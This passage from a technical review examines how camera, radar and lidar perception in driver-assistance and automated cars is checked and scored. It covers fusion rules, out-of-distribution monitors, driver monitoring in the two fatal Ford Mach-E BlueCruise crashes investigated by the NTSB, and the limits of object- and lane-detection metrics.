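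The conditions that are hard for both sensors depend on the pair. Dense fog blinds both cameras and lidar but affects radar much less. An unusual shape, such as an overturned trailer, may match nothing in the camera network's training data and also reflect little of the radar's signal back to the car. Sämann and colleagues also suggest combining several networks, or checking a fast network against a slower and more robust one. Glare or dirt in a camera image affects every network that processes it, and networks trained on the same data probably share its gaps.

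Software can give the camera and radar a shared weakness even when their physical limits differ. If it acts on radar echoes from stationary objects only after the camera confirms them, the radar cannot compensate when the camera misses those objects.

The fusion rule also affects how much a second sensor helps with misses. The table below assumes that each sensor raises a false alarm at 0.1 percent of places with no obstacle, and that these false alarms are independent. It also assumes that the third sensor is as good as the other two and has the same weakness.

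| Fusion rule | Misses if independent | Misses with the hard objects above | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two sensors is enough | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Both sensors must agree | 1.99% | 1.75% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.51% | 0.0003% |

Requiring two sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly twice as many objects as a single sensor. Requiring a majority of three looks like an excellent compromise as long as the sensors' misses are independent. With the shared weakness, it misses twice as many objects as a system that accepts a detection from either of two sensors.

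Manufacturers can require different sensor evidence for different vehicle responses. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a radar detection of a moving object can be enough for a collision warning, but emergency braking requires high confidence from radar and camera combined.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

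A monitor, or supervisor, estimates whether the classifier's output can be trusted, but does not look for objects itself. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) describes the usual form, in which the monitor computes an anomaly score $d$ and rejects the classifier's output if $d$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested such a monitor on street images. For each pixel, it compares the network's output $o$ with the outputs for correctly classified training pixels of the same class $c$, which have the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance $S_c$:

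$$d = \sqrt{(o-\mu_c)\,S_c^{-1}\,(o-\mu_c)^T}$$

With a single output value, $d$ would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. If correctly classified road pixels have a mean confidence of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a road pixel with a confidence of 0.85 has $d = 5$.

The researchers set an example target for three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes: a risk of at most 15 percent after rejection, with at least half of the pixels remaining. They defined risk as one minus the ratio of the overlap between the predicted and true areas to their combined area. The table shows the percentage of pixels that remained once the monitor had reduced the risk to 15 percent.

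| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other German cities | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| KITTI, Karlsruhe | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3 | 0.01 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

On the American images, the monitor could meet the risk target only by rejecting more than 99 percent of the pixels, which left too little of the image to steer by. With the best network, keeping half of the pixels would have meant a risk of almost 29 percent. On several image sets, stricter rejection even increased PSPNet's risk, because the monitor removed correctly classified pixels before misclassified ones.

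Part of the collapse reflects differences in labels and camera angles more than unfamiliar roads. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so a network can lose points for a sensible answer, and some BDD100K cameras do not face straight ahead. On the other hand, the test overstated the monitor's performance by adapting the range of thresholds to each image, which Henriksson and colleagues consider infeasible in a moving car. They also point out that the vehicle must still respond to a rejected prediction by proceeding with caution, because rejecting it does not remove the danger.

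A monitor of this type shares some of the weaknesses of the network it supervises, because it works with that network's output. If an unfamiliar object produces a typical, confident "road" output, the monitor gives it a low anomaly score. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) reports Henriksson's earlier experiments, which paired three supervisors with four networks. The supervisors improved almost linearly with the networks. Once a network began to overfit, memorising its training images, its supervisor quickly got worse and eventually could not tell ordinary images from random noise. The experiments used small pictures of everyday things and animals, not driving scenes.

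Salvi and colleagues' monitor predicts whether the detector will make a mistake from the weather, type of road, time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness, without using the network's output. It groups similar conditions around typical examples and learns a rule for each group that an engineer can read. The groups are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong to one to a greater or lesser degree. Training produced ten groups, and the rules for two of them predicted unreliable detection, including one for dark city streets on clear nights.

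They compared the monitor with four alternatives on images the monitor had not seen in training, after excluding the two unreliable groups. These are the results for hazardous misses, as percentages of all images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses flagged | Hazardous misses not flagged | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
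| Decision tree | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interfered, but it flagged none of the hazardous misses. This table therefore does not support the abstract's claim that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. Salvi and colleagues argue that little was left to gain once they had excluded the unreliable conditions. That may be true of hazardous misses, of which there were only about a dozen, but not of detection errors in general. These affected about 41 percent of the images in the fuzzy monitor's test, and the monitor flagged one in 24 of them.

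Flagged and unflagged misses should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals in the table range from 0.38 to 0.57 percent, so the comparison may have used different images for different monitors. The totals are also far below the 23 percent per frame in the same paper's safety case, so the two calculations evidently count hazardous misses differently.

### When a better network makes its monitor less useful

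If the network alone would cause crashes at a rate $r$ and a monitor prevents a share $c$ of them, known as its coverage, the vehicle's crash rate is $r(1-c)$. Lowering $r$ is sure to reduce this rate only if $c$ does not fall. Engineers who hope to test a monitor once and keep it while they improve the network are therefore assuming that its coverage will not fall.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), using a simulated automated car rather than a driver-assistance system. A neural network drove the car through city traffic, and a separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. Then they replayed every crash with the monitor active for the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth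 versions.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In the heavier vehicle traffic, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both had it. After the extra training, the network could handle many of the situations that the monitor could also have handled, so a larger share of the remaining ones was too difficult for both. Assuming that the monitor's coverage stayed the same would have led to underestimating the fifth version's crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

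Terrosi and colleagues report crashes every few kilometres, far more often than real cars crash, and present their numbers only as proof that the effect exists. How common the effect is in mature systems is unknown. Still, a manufacturer who updates a classifier has to test it again together with its monitor, because old results for the monitor may no longer apply.

### Reduced function and handover

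An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has something safer to do. It can lower its speed, increase the gap to the vehicle ahead, end hands-free driving or give control back to the driver.

Ford's BlueCruise, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, has several such steps. It needs visible lane markings on both sides. Its hands-free mode works only on mapped motorways. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026), these make up 97 percent of highways without intersections or traffic signals in the United States and Canada. If the driver accelerates beyond 80 mph (129 km/h), the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. A closed or narrowed lane typically ends hands-free driving, but road works alone do not.

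Ford designed the 2022 Mach-E's cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow down for a detected vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge supports. So between 65 and 80 mph (105 and 129 km/h), drivers could take their hands off the wheel even though cruise control would not slow down for these vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

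Handover also requires the system to detect that something is wrong. A car can warn the driver when it loses the lane markings, but if it misses a stopped vehicle, it has no signal to trigger a warning.

### The driver as the last check

A driver, like a monitor, can come to catch a smaller share of the system's misses. Suppose a system misses ten stopped vehicles over some long distance and the driver fails to catch 1 percent of its misses, which leads to 0.1 crashes on average. If an update halves the misses, but the driver trusts the system more and now fails to catch 3 percent, the average rises to 0.15. Driver monitoring is meant to prevent this.

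In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car gives an alert. If the driver still does not look up, the car gives more urgent alerts and finally brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 seconds could avoid every alert while watching the road only 4 percent of the time. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

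Two fatal crashes in 2024, described here mainly from the NTSB's final report, tested all of these checks. In both, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night, moments after a vehicle ahead had swerved around it.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2024 | 3 March 2024 |
| Speed | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h, in a work zone |
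| Stationary vehicles | A Honda in the centre lane | A disabled Toyota in the left lane and a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help |
| Killed | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both cars |
| Ford driver | Distracted, probably by the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, and probably using a phone |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |

Both Fords were travelling too fast for cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle, so even a perfect classifier would not have made it slow the cars. That left emergency braking, which requires high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar-camera systems to reach that confidence under such conditions. The NTSB agrees that both situations were probably beyond the system's capabilities, and notes that a recent federal standard covers them.

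It is unknown whether the San Antonio car's network detected the Honda. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections and confidence recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. In Philadelphia, the module did save camera images, which show the stopped Hyundai.

The driver's glances in San Antonio are better documented. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. In between, he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time a short look at the road was enough to end the alert.

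At the second alert, the car was about 270 metres from the Honda. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, braking at 6 m/s², would have needed 143 metres to stop, and so would have had to notice the Honda at least 4.3 seconds before impact. There was probably enough room to stop if the Honda was already visible, but the car ahead may still have been hiding it. That car's driver gave estimates ranging from 5 to 15 seconds for the time between her lane change and the crash.

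On the same trip, more than five minutes before the crash, BlueCruise twice left hands-free mode and prompted the driver to hold the wheel. Both times he did so within two seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 67 metres. Two responses from one driver are limited evidence, and they show when his hands moved, not when he understood the traffic ahead. They are also a best case, because he received no prompt to take over for the Honda. Risk ratings that rely on the driver's control of the vehicle need to allow for the difference between prompted and unprompted responses.

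In Philadelphia, the monitoring system also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and Ford had not designed it to recognise impairment. A separate Ford feature checks for signs of drowsiness in the driver's steering, so it works only when the driver is steering. The Philadelphia driver was later charged with DUI homicide, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on it.

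According to ArcaMax, Ford's spokesperson Amy Mast responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment a key factor. The lack of defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns how Ford designed the system. Alcohol impairment fits the Philadelphia crash better than the one in San Antonio, where the impaired driver was in the stationary Honda and police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to KTVZ.

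The NTSB wants Ford's monitoring to add up short distractions over a longer period and to recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. It also wants BlueCruise to work only while emergency braking is on, since drivers could turn it off and continue hands-free, although it was on in San Antonio.

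## What object-detection scores say about safety

None of the checks between the classifier and the controls can recover an object that no sensor reports, so safety depends heavily on how good the detector is. Engineers usually score a detector by running it on recorded drives, with no car reacting to its output, and comparing that output with labels people have given the objects.

### Precision, recall and average precision

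Most scores build on two ratios. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A detector that finds 90 of 100 obstacles and raises 50 false alarms has a recall of 90 percent and a precision of 64 percent.

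Both ratios change with the confidence threshold. Average precision covers all thresholds at once, as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the formula

$$AP = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\,dr$$

where $p(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$. The maximum means that each level of recall gets the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Suppose that a scene contains four cars and the detector reports five, in this order of confidence:

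| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | No | 60% | 75% |

Precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 0.75 over the next quarter. It is 0 over the last quarter because the detector never finds the fourth car. The average precision is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.69$.

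Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of a detector's average precision scores across all classes. If a detector has ten classes and only its score for pedestrians falls, from 0.8 to 0.4, its mAP falls by just 0.04.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a public set of recorded drives, gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects found. Researchers still rely on both mAP and NDS. *GraphBEV++* (2026), for instance, uses them to evaluate its detector.

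### Calibration

Average precision depends only on the order of the confidences, not on their values. If every confidence in the table were halved, the average precision would still be 0.69, but software with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard all five detections, including the three correct ones.

Calibration is the property that average precision leaves out. A detector is well calibrated if, among its detections with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 percent are correct. To measure this, engineers sort the detections into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's mean confidence with its share of correct detections. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ detections, the expected calibration error is

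$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share correct}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

If a detector reports 100 objects with a confidence of 0.9 and only 80 are real, its calibration error is 0.1. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), is 0.17. With a confidence of 0.8, which matches the share of correct detections, the score would be 0.16. The two scores are close because the Brier score also penalises uncertainty, and a detector that is right 80% of the time is uncertain even when its confidence is accurate.

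A detector can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in conditions that matter for safety. Suppose that one always reports a confidence of 0.9 and is right 95 percent of the time by day and 70 percent by night. If four fifths of its detections come from daytime, it is right 90 percent of the time overall, so its calibration error over the whole data set is zero. Calibration also leaves out missed objects, because a car that the detector misses has no box and therefore no confidence to check.

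### What counts as a correct detection

All of these formulas need someone to decide whether a detection and a labelled object belong together. A common test is intersection over union, which divides the overlap of the detected box $D$ and the labelled box $G$ by their combined area:

$$IoU = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

The KITTI benchmark requires an intersection over union of 0.7 between the predicted and labelled boxes for a match, and the older Pascal VOC benchmark requires 0.5. NuScenes uses the distance between the centres of the boxes instead.

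*Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections in Automated Driving* (Hoss, 2023) collects the decisions that go into such a test. In one example, the detector finds only the rear of a lorry. If the lorry is 12 metres long and the detected box covers its last four metres, the centres are 4 metres apart and the IoU is 0.33. Under common thresholds, the lorry counts as missed and the box as a false alarm, although a car driving behind needs only the position of the lorry's rear.

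The table shows the same output scored under two sets of rules. The strict rules require centres within 2 metres, the right class and one box per object. The lenient rules accept any class and several boxes, as long as the near edge is in the right place.

| Detector output | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| Car, correctly outlined | 1 TP | 1 TP |
| Rear four metres of a lorry | 1 FP, 1 FN | 1 TP |
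| Two boxes for one pedestrian | 1 TP, 1 FP | 1 TP |
| Cyclist labelled as a pedestrian | 1 FP, 1 FN | 1 TP |
| **Precision** | **40%** | **100%** |
| **Recall** | **50%** | **100%** |

The lenient set suits emergency braking, while software that predicts where the cyclist will go needs the correct class. A detection can also count as a match when its position error is dangerous. If the detector places a stopped car 1.5 metres too far away, a rule that allows 2 metres of error accepts the detection, but a planner set to stop one metre short of the car would hit it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that the usual measures treat many kinds of error alike, and proposes a measure that checks the box with simple geometric constraints. In closed-loop simulation, the measure's results agreed with how often the simulated vehicle crashed.

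Scoring also needs rules for time and distance. According to Hoss, the nuScenes tracking benchmark excludes objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on their class. A car at 100 km/h that needs 78 metres to stop has to start responding well outside that range. The benchmark also evaluates only two frames per second, so a run of fourteen misses at 30 frames per second can fall entirely between two evaluated frames. It compares each detection with the scene as it was when the sensors recorded it, so even the obstacle detector that takes 7.7 seconds per image would lose no points for being slow.

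Hoss also applied the checklist to an earlier test of his own and had to mark several of the test's rules as unpublished. One unpublished rule was that he analysed objects only while nothing blocked the sensor's view of them. Anyone comparing two published recall figures therefore first has to find out whether the tests counted the same things.

### The case for counting errors

In a 2020 paper, Xu, Ruan and Huang defined numerical risk measures for neural networks and a method for estimating how likely and how severe a violation would be. Mirzarazi and colleagues, responding to that paper, prefer to count errors because counting takes fewer resources and is more practical for large networks. They object to calculating risk on the grounds that the architectures are complex and that developers implement them in many ways. They present this as a belief, without a supporting calculation or experiment.

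Weighting each miss by how dangerous it is requires only the network's output and a record of the traffic around the car. The number of layers doesn't matter for this, though it may well be a problem for methods that have to trace disturbances through the network. Weighting misses is a third option, besides analysing risk inside the network and simply counting misses from its output.

True negatives, one of the four counts in a confusion matrix, are also unavailable for a detector. Hoss points out that nobody can count them in a list of objects, because the list has no entries for empty road. Building a full confusion matrix requires first dividing the scene into pixels, cells or a fixed set of candidates.

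The main objection to counts is that they ignore which object the detector missed and where. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount. Counts also ignore how long a miss lasts, because detection measures disregard how boxes relate over time (*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, 2024).

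Despite these objections, count-based scores predicted crashes well in a simulation study by Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 16 lidar detectors, one at a time, in the same simulated automated car on 36 urban routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. The absolute correlation with the number of collisions was 0.903 for average precision and 0.907 for NDS. Weighting each object by the inverse of its distance raised the correlation for average precision to 0.955. Two more elaborate measures, which compare the path planned from the detector's output with the path planned from the true objects, had weaker correlations, 0.770 and 0.653.

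This is good evidence that counts can rank detectors. It also supports the argument that counts save time, since computing the scores took about four minutes and driving one detector around the routes took three days. But the 16 detectors were two versions of each of eight designs, one saved halfway through training and one at the end, so some of the differences in quality were probably large and easy to detect. With so few detectors, the correlation of 0.903 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.97, even if we treat them as independent. Schreier and colleagues stress that they used only one planner. Their software also passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames, which removed brief false alarms before they could affect the driving.

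A correlation also does not measure the level of risk. It would have been the same if every detector had caused ten times as many collisions. Engineers can therefore use counts to choose the better of two detectors, but not to derive the safe level that Mirzarazi and colleagues leave unspecified.

### Classes that are easy to confuse

Counts are more informative when engineers break them down by pairs of classes. In *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg developed a way to predict, without a separate test set, which pairs a trained network will confuse. Their network sorts pictures of German traffic signs into 43 classes, so there are $43 \times 42 = 1806$ possible confusions.

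For each class, they collected the network's raw scores on the training images and described them by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The less the distributions of two classes $a$ and $b$ overlap, the greater their Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d_{ab} = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_a-\mu_b)^T\,\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_a|\,|\Sigma_b|}}$$

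Here $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of the two covariances. The network's vulnerability to confusing the two classes is

$$v_{ab} = 1 - \frac{d_{ab}}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two classes. Agarwal and colleagues called the top quarter of values high, the bottom quarter low and the rest moderate.

The network made 388 errors on 10,000 test images. Of these, 284 were high-vulnerability confusions, 103 were moderate and one was low. If the errors had been spread evenly over all class pairs, about 97 would have been in the high group.

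The likely confusions were also the hardest to catch. Agarwal and colleagues added networks that classified the sign's shape, its colours and then its exact type, and withheld the result whenever these outputs conflicted with the main network's. This stopped 94 percent of the moderate errors but only 79 percent of the high ones, or 69 percent with noise added to the images. Without the noise, the error rate among images that still received a decision fell from 3.88 to 0.69 percent, but 561 images received none, including 238 that the main network had classified correctly.

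A classifier may be likely to confuse two signs without the mistake being dangerous. A car can respond to two similar warning signs in the same way, but signs for 30 and 80 km/h, which share a shape and colours, set very different speed limits. In a second study of traffic signs, *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* (2021), the same researchers therefore score each confusion by severity as well as vulnerability, and ask for stronger evidence against the riskier ones.

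The same reasoning applies to objects on the road. If $n_{ab}$ is the number of times that a detector mistakes class $a$ for class $b$, and $C_{ab}$ is the harm from the response that follows, the total harm is

$$\sum_{a \neq b} n_{ab}\,C_{ab}$$

Suppose a detector confuses lorries with buses 40 times and mistakes tyre debris for a tar patch twice. Emergency braking responds the same way to lorries and buses, so $C_{ab}$ is close to zero for that pair. Removing the 40 lorry-bus errors would improve accuracy far more than removing the other two, but would make the car hardly any safer.

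Harm also depends on the direction of the mistake. Mistaking debris for a tar patch is usually worse than mistaking a tar patch for debris, but $v_{ab}$ is the same for both. Whether two classes call for the same response depends on the driver-assistance function, as with the scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian.

### Five of nine objects

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes the harm from missing an object in the score. The online copy dates from December 2025, but Hoss cited the work in 2023 as a conference paper from 2020.

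One example is a street scene from the KITTI dataset with nine labelled objects. The detector finds five and makes no false detections, so its precision is 5/5, or 100 percent, and its recall is 5/9, or 55.6 percent. Two of the four missed objects, including a cyclist, are close enough to be critical, and the safety score is 0.

The calculation starts from two ordinary measures. One subtracts the misses and false alarms, as a share of the real objects, from 1, which gives $1 - 4/9 = 0.56$. The other is the average overlap of the detected boxes with the labelled ones. If that overlap were perfect, the mean of the two would be 0.78. The metric then multiplies this by a factor for the worst consequence of any critical miss:

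| Likely result of the collision | Factor | Highest possible score in this scene |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Probably fatal | 0 | 0 |

The factor depends on the estimated impact speed and on whether the other road user has a crumple zone. A cyclist has none, and a collision at the speeds in the example would probably be fatal. But Volk and colleagues raised the speeds in the recording so that a collision would occur. At the real speeds, the cyclist might not have been critical, and the same five detections could have scored up to 0.78, which is "very good" on their scale. The example shows how the metric works but doesn't measure how dangerous the detector was.

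Only the worst miss counts, so overlooking one cyclist gives the same factor as overlooking five. The score also falls when the detector takes longer than 0.1 seconds to find an object that has come within the safety distance, and it reaches zero when the delay equals the car's braking time. Oddly, this means that a given delay lowers the score less when the car needs longer to brake. At 100 km/h, a one-second delay reduces the score by 20 percent if the car can brake at 6 m/s², but by only 10 percent on snow, where it can brake at 3 m/s². The safety distance is also longer on snow, so the delay is counted from an earlier moment, which tends to lower the score.

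Volk and colleagues compared their score with mAP for three camera detectors, on KITTI and on simulated roads:

| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: safety score | Rural road: mAP | Rural road: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

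The order changes on the motorway, where RRC found only 4 percent of the objects and has the lowest mAP, but has the highest safety score because it found more of the relevant objects. Its score of 0.79 on the rural road comes from a scene with only two objects, one too far away to be relevant. The scale labels scores between 0.4 and 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries", but the paper does not compare the scores with any record of injuries or crashes, so these labels are a convention.

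A later metric, *EPSM* (2025), also weights missed objects by how critical they are and how severe a collision would be. It omits tracking to reduce computation, so it does not directly measure how long an object stays undetected.

### Braking effort as a measure

Kaul and colleagues express each error as the braking that goes with it. Suppose that an object is at distance $R$, the car is closing on it at speed $\Delta v$, and the brakes respond after a delay $t_r$. The deceleration that just avoids a collision is then

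$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_r)}$$

For a false alarm, they multiply the average of this value by the time that the false object persists. The result, False Speed Reduction (FSR), is the speed that the car would lose for no reason. For a miss, they take the highest value reached while the object remains undetected, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR):

$$FSR = N\,T\,\bar a \qquad\qquad MDR = \max_i a_i$$

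$N$ is the number of frames with the error, and $T$ is the time between them. For misses, the full calculation also includes the object's acceleration.

Unlike recall, MDR depends on how long the detector misses an object that the car is approaching. For a car travelling at 100 km/h, with the paper's delay of 0.3 seconds, the MDR is 5.5 m/s² if the detector first detects a stationary vehicle at 78 metres. If it misses the vehicle for another 14 frames at 30 frames a second, the distance falls to 65 metres and the MDR rises to 6.8 m/s². After 14 more missed frames, the distance is 52 metres and the MDR is 8.8 m/s².

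Kaul and colleagues applied both measures to three combinations of detector and tracker on recordings from nuScenes and a similar data set, Argoverse 2. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar alone, while BEVFusion adds cameras. These are the results for cars on nuScenes, with each missed or false object counted once, however long the error lasted:

| System | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) | False cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
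|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

The new measure reverses the order of AB3DMOT and CenterPoint on false alarms. AB3DMOT reports fewer false cars but would cause 50% more needless braking, because its false cars persist for longer or require harder braking. For misses, total MDR ranks the three systems in the same order as a simple count, for both cars and trucks on both data sets. This fits Schreier and colleagues' finding that counts rank systems well.

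Most errors were mild. Only 21 to 24 percent of the missed cars on nuScenes required 4 m/s² or more, the paper's threshold for a critical miss. Even this share is a large overestimate, because the calculation ignores lanes and includes any object that could collide with the car within five seconds if both accelerated, braked or swerved within set limits. Two vehicles 20 metres apart sideways could touch after swerving towards each other for three seconds. About 90 percent of the critical misses were outside the car's path, typically by more than 20 metres.

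The number of critical misses across all three systems fell from 2,946 to 47 under a stricter test, which assumes that everyone keeps moving as before. This test can exclude collisions that begin with a swerve, so the true number may be anywhere between the two. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth examining, but state that the measures are not suitable for safety certification.

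FSR can also overstate how much speed a false object would make the car lose. The worst falsely detected car has an FSR of 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is more speed than any car could lose. The recorded car never braked for the false object, so the formula counts the same braking again in every frame. The software also averages the deceleration only over frames in which the false object is in the way, then multiplies that average by the object's whole lifetime. A false object that lasts ten seconds and requires braking at 3 m/s² for one second should reduce the car's speed by 3 m/s, but it gets an FSR of 30 m/s.

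The comparison between systems also depends on calibration. All three used a confidence threshold of 0.1, which produces a different balance of misses and false alarms in each detector. BEVFusion's low FSR and high number of misses may partly reflect that this threshold is stricter for it than for the others.

### What the weighted scores assume about the vehicle

Any score that weights errors by their consequences contains a simple model of how the vehicle drives.

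| Score | Assumed behaviour of the vehicle | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-weighted average precision | None; a near object counts as dangerous | Whether the object is ahead or behind |
| Difference between planned paths | The vehicle drives as the planner in the test would | Other planners, and this planner's own mistakes |
| Safety score of Volk and colleagues | The vehicle brakes as hard as the weather allows, but not for an object it has missed | A second sensor or a driver who sees the object |
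| FSR | The vehicle brakes for every false object within reach | Filters against false alarms, and a driver who presses the accelerator |
| MDR | The vehicle brakes 0.3 seconds after detection, at up to 10 m/s² | Steering, and any lower limit on braking |

The movements of other road users must be modelled too, and pedestrians and cyclists are hard to predict because they can change direction within a step or two. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its measure of how important each one is to detect.

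These models are for automated vehicles, and driver-assistance systems often behave differently. Unless emergency braking or the driver stepped in, adaptive cruise control limited to braking at 3.5 m/s² would hit a missed vehicle with an MDR of 5 m/s², even though that MDR looks survivable. Even a detector with a perfect MDR of zero would not have made the Mach-E's cruise control slow down for the stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

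## What lane-detection scores say about steering

A lane line doesn't fit into a bounding box, so researchers score lane detectors differently from object detectors. The usual scores come from the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge, whose images show only motorways. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), which introduced the anchor-based detector LaneATT, already called the challenge's results saturated and its measure permissive.

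### Accuracy and F1

Annotators mark each lane line as a series of points, one for each of a set $H$ of image rows. For every row $i$, $tp_i$ is 1 if the detected line lies within 20 pixels of the marked one, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is the share of rows that pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} tp_i$$

The F1 score counts whole lines. A detected line is a true positive if its accuracy exceeds 0.85, and F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

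$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an image has four lines and the detector misplaces one, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, whichever line it is. But an error in the car's own lane can shift its path, while an error in the far edge of the next lane has little effect on lane centring. Sato and Chen object to scoring these errors equally. They also object to counting every row the same, since the road close to the car matters more for control, and they see no justification for either threshold.

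Newer benchmarks score lane detection in much the same way. According to *LanePerf* (2025), F1 is still the most common measure, and a line usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the marked line exceeds 0.5. Sato and Chen note that these benchmarks draw the marked line as a strip 30 pixels wide, which makes the test almost equivalent to TuSimple's.

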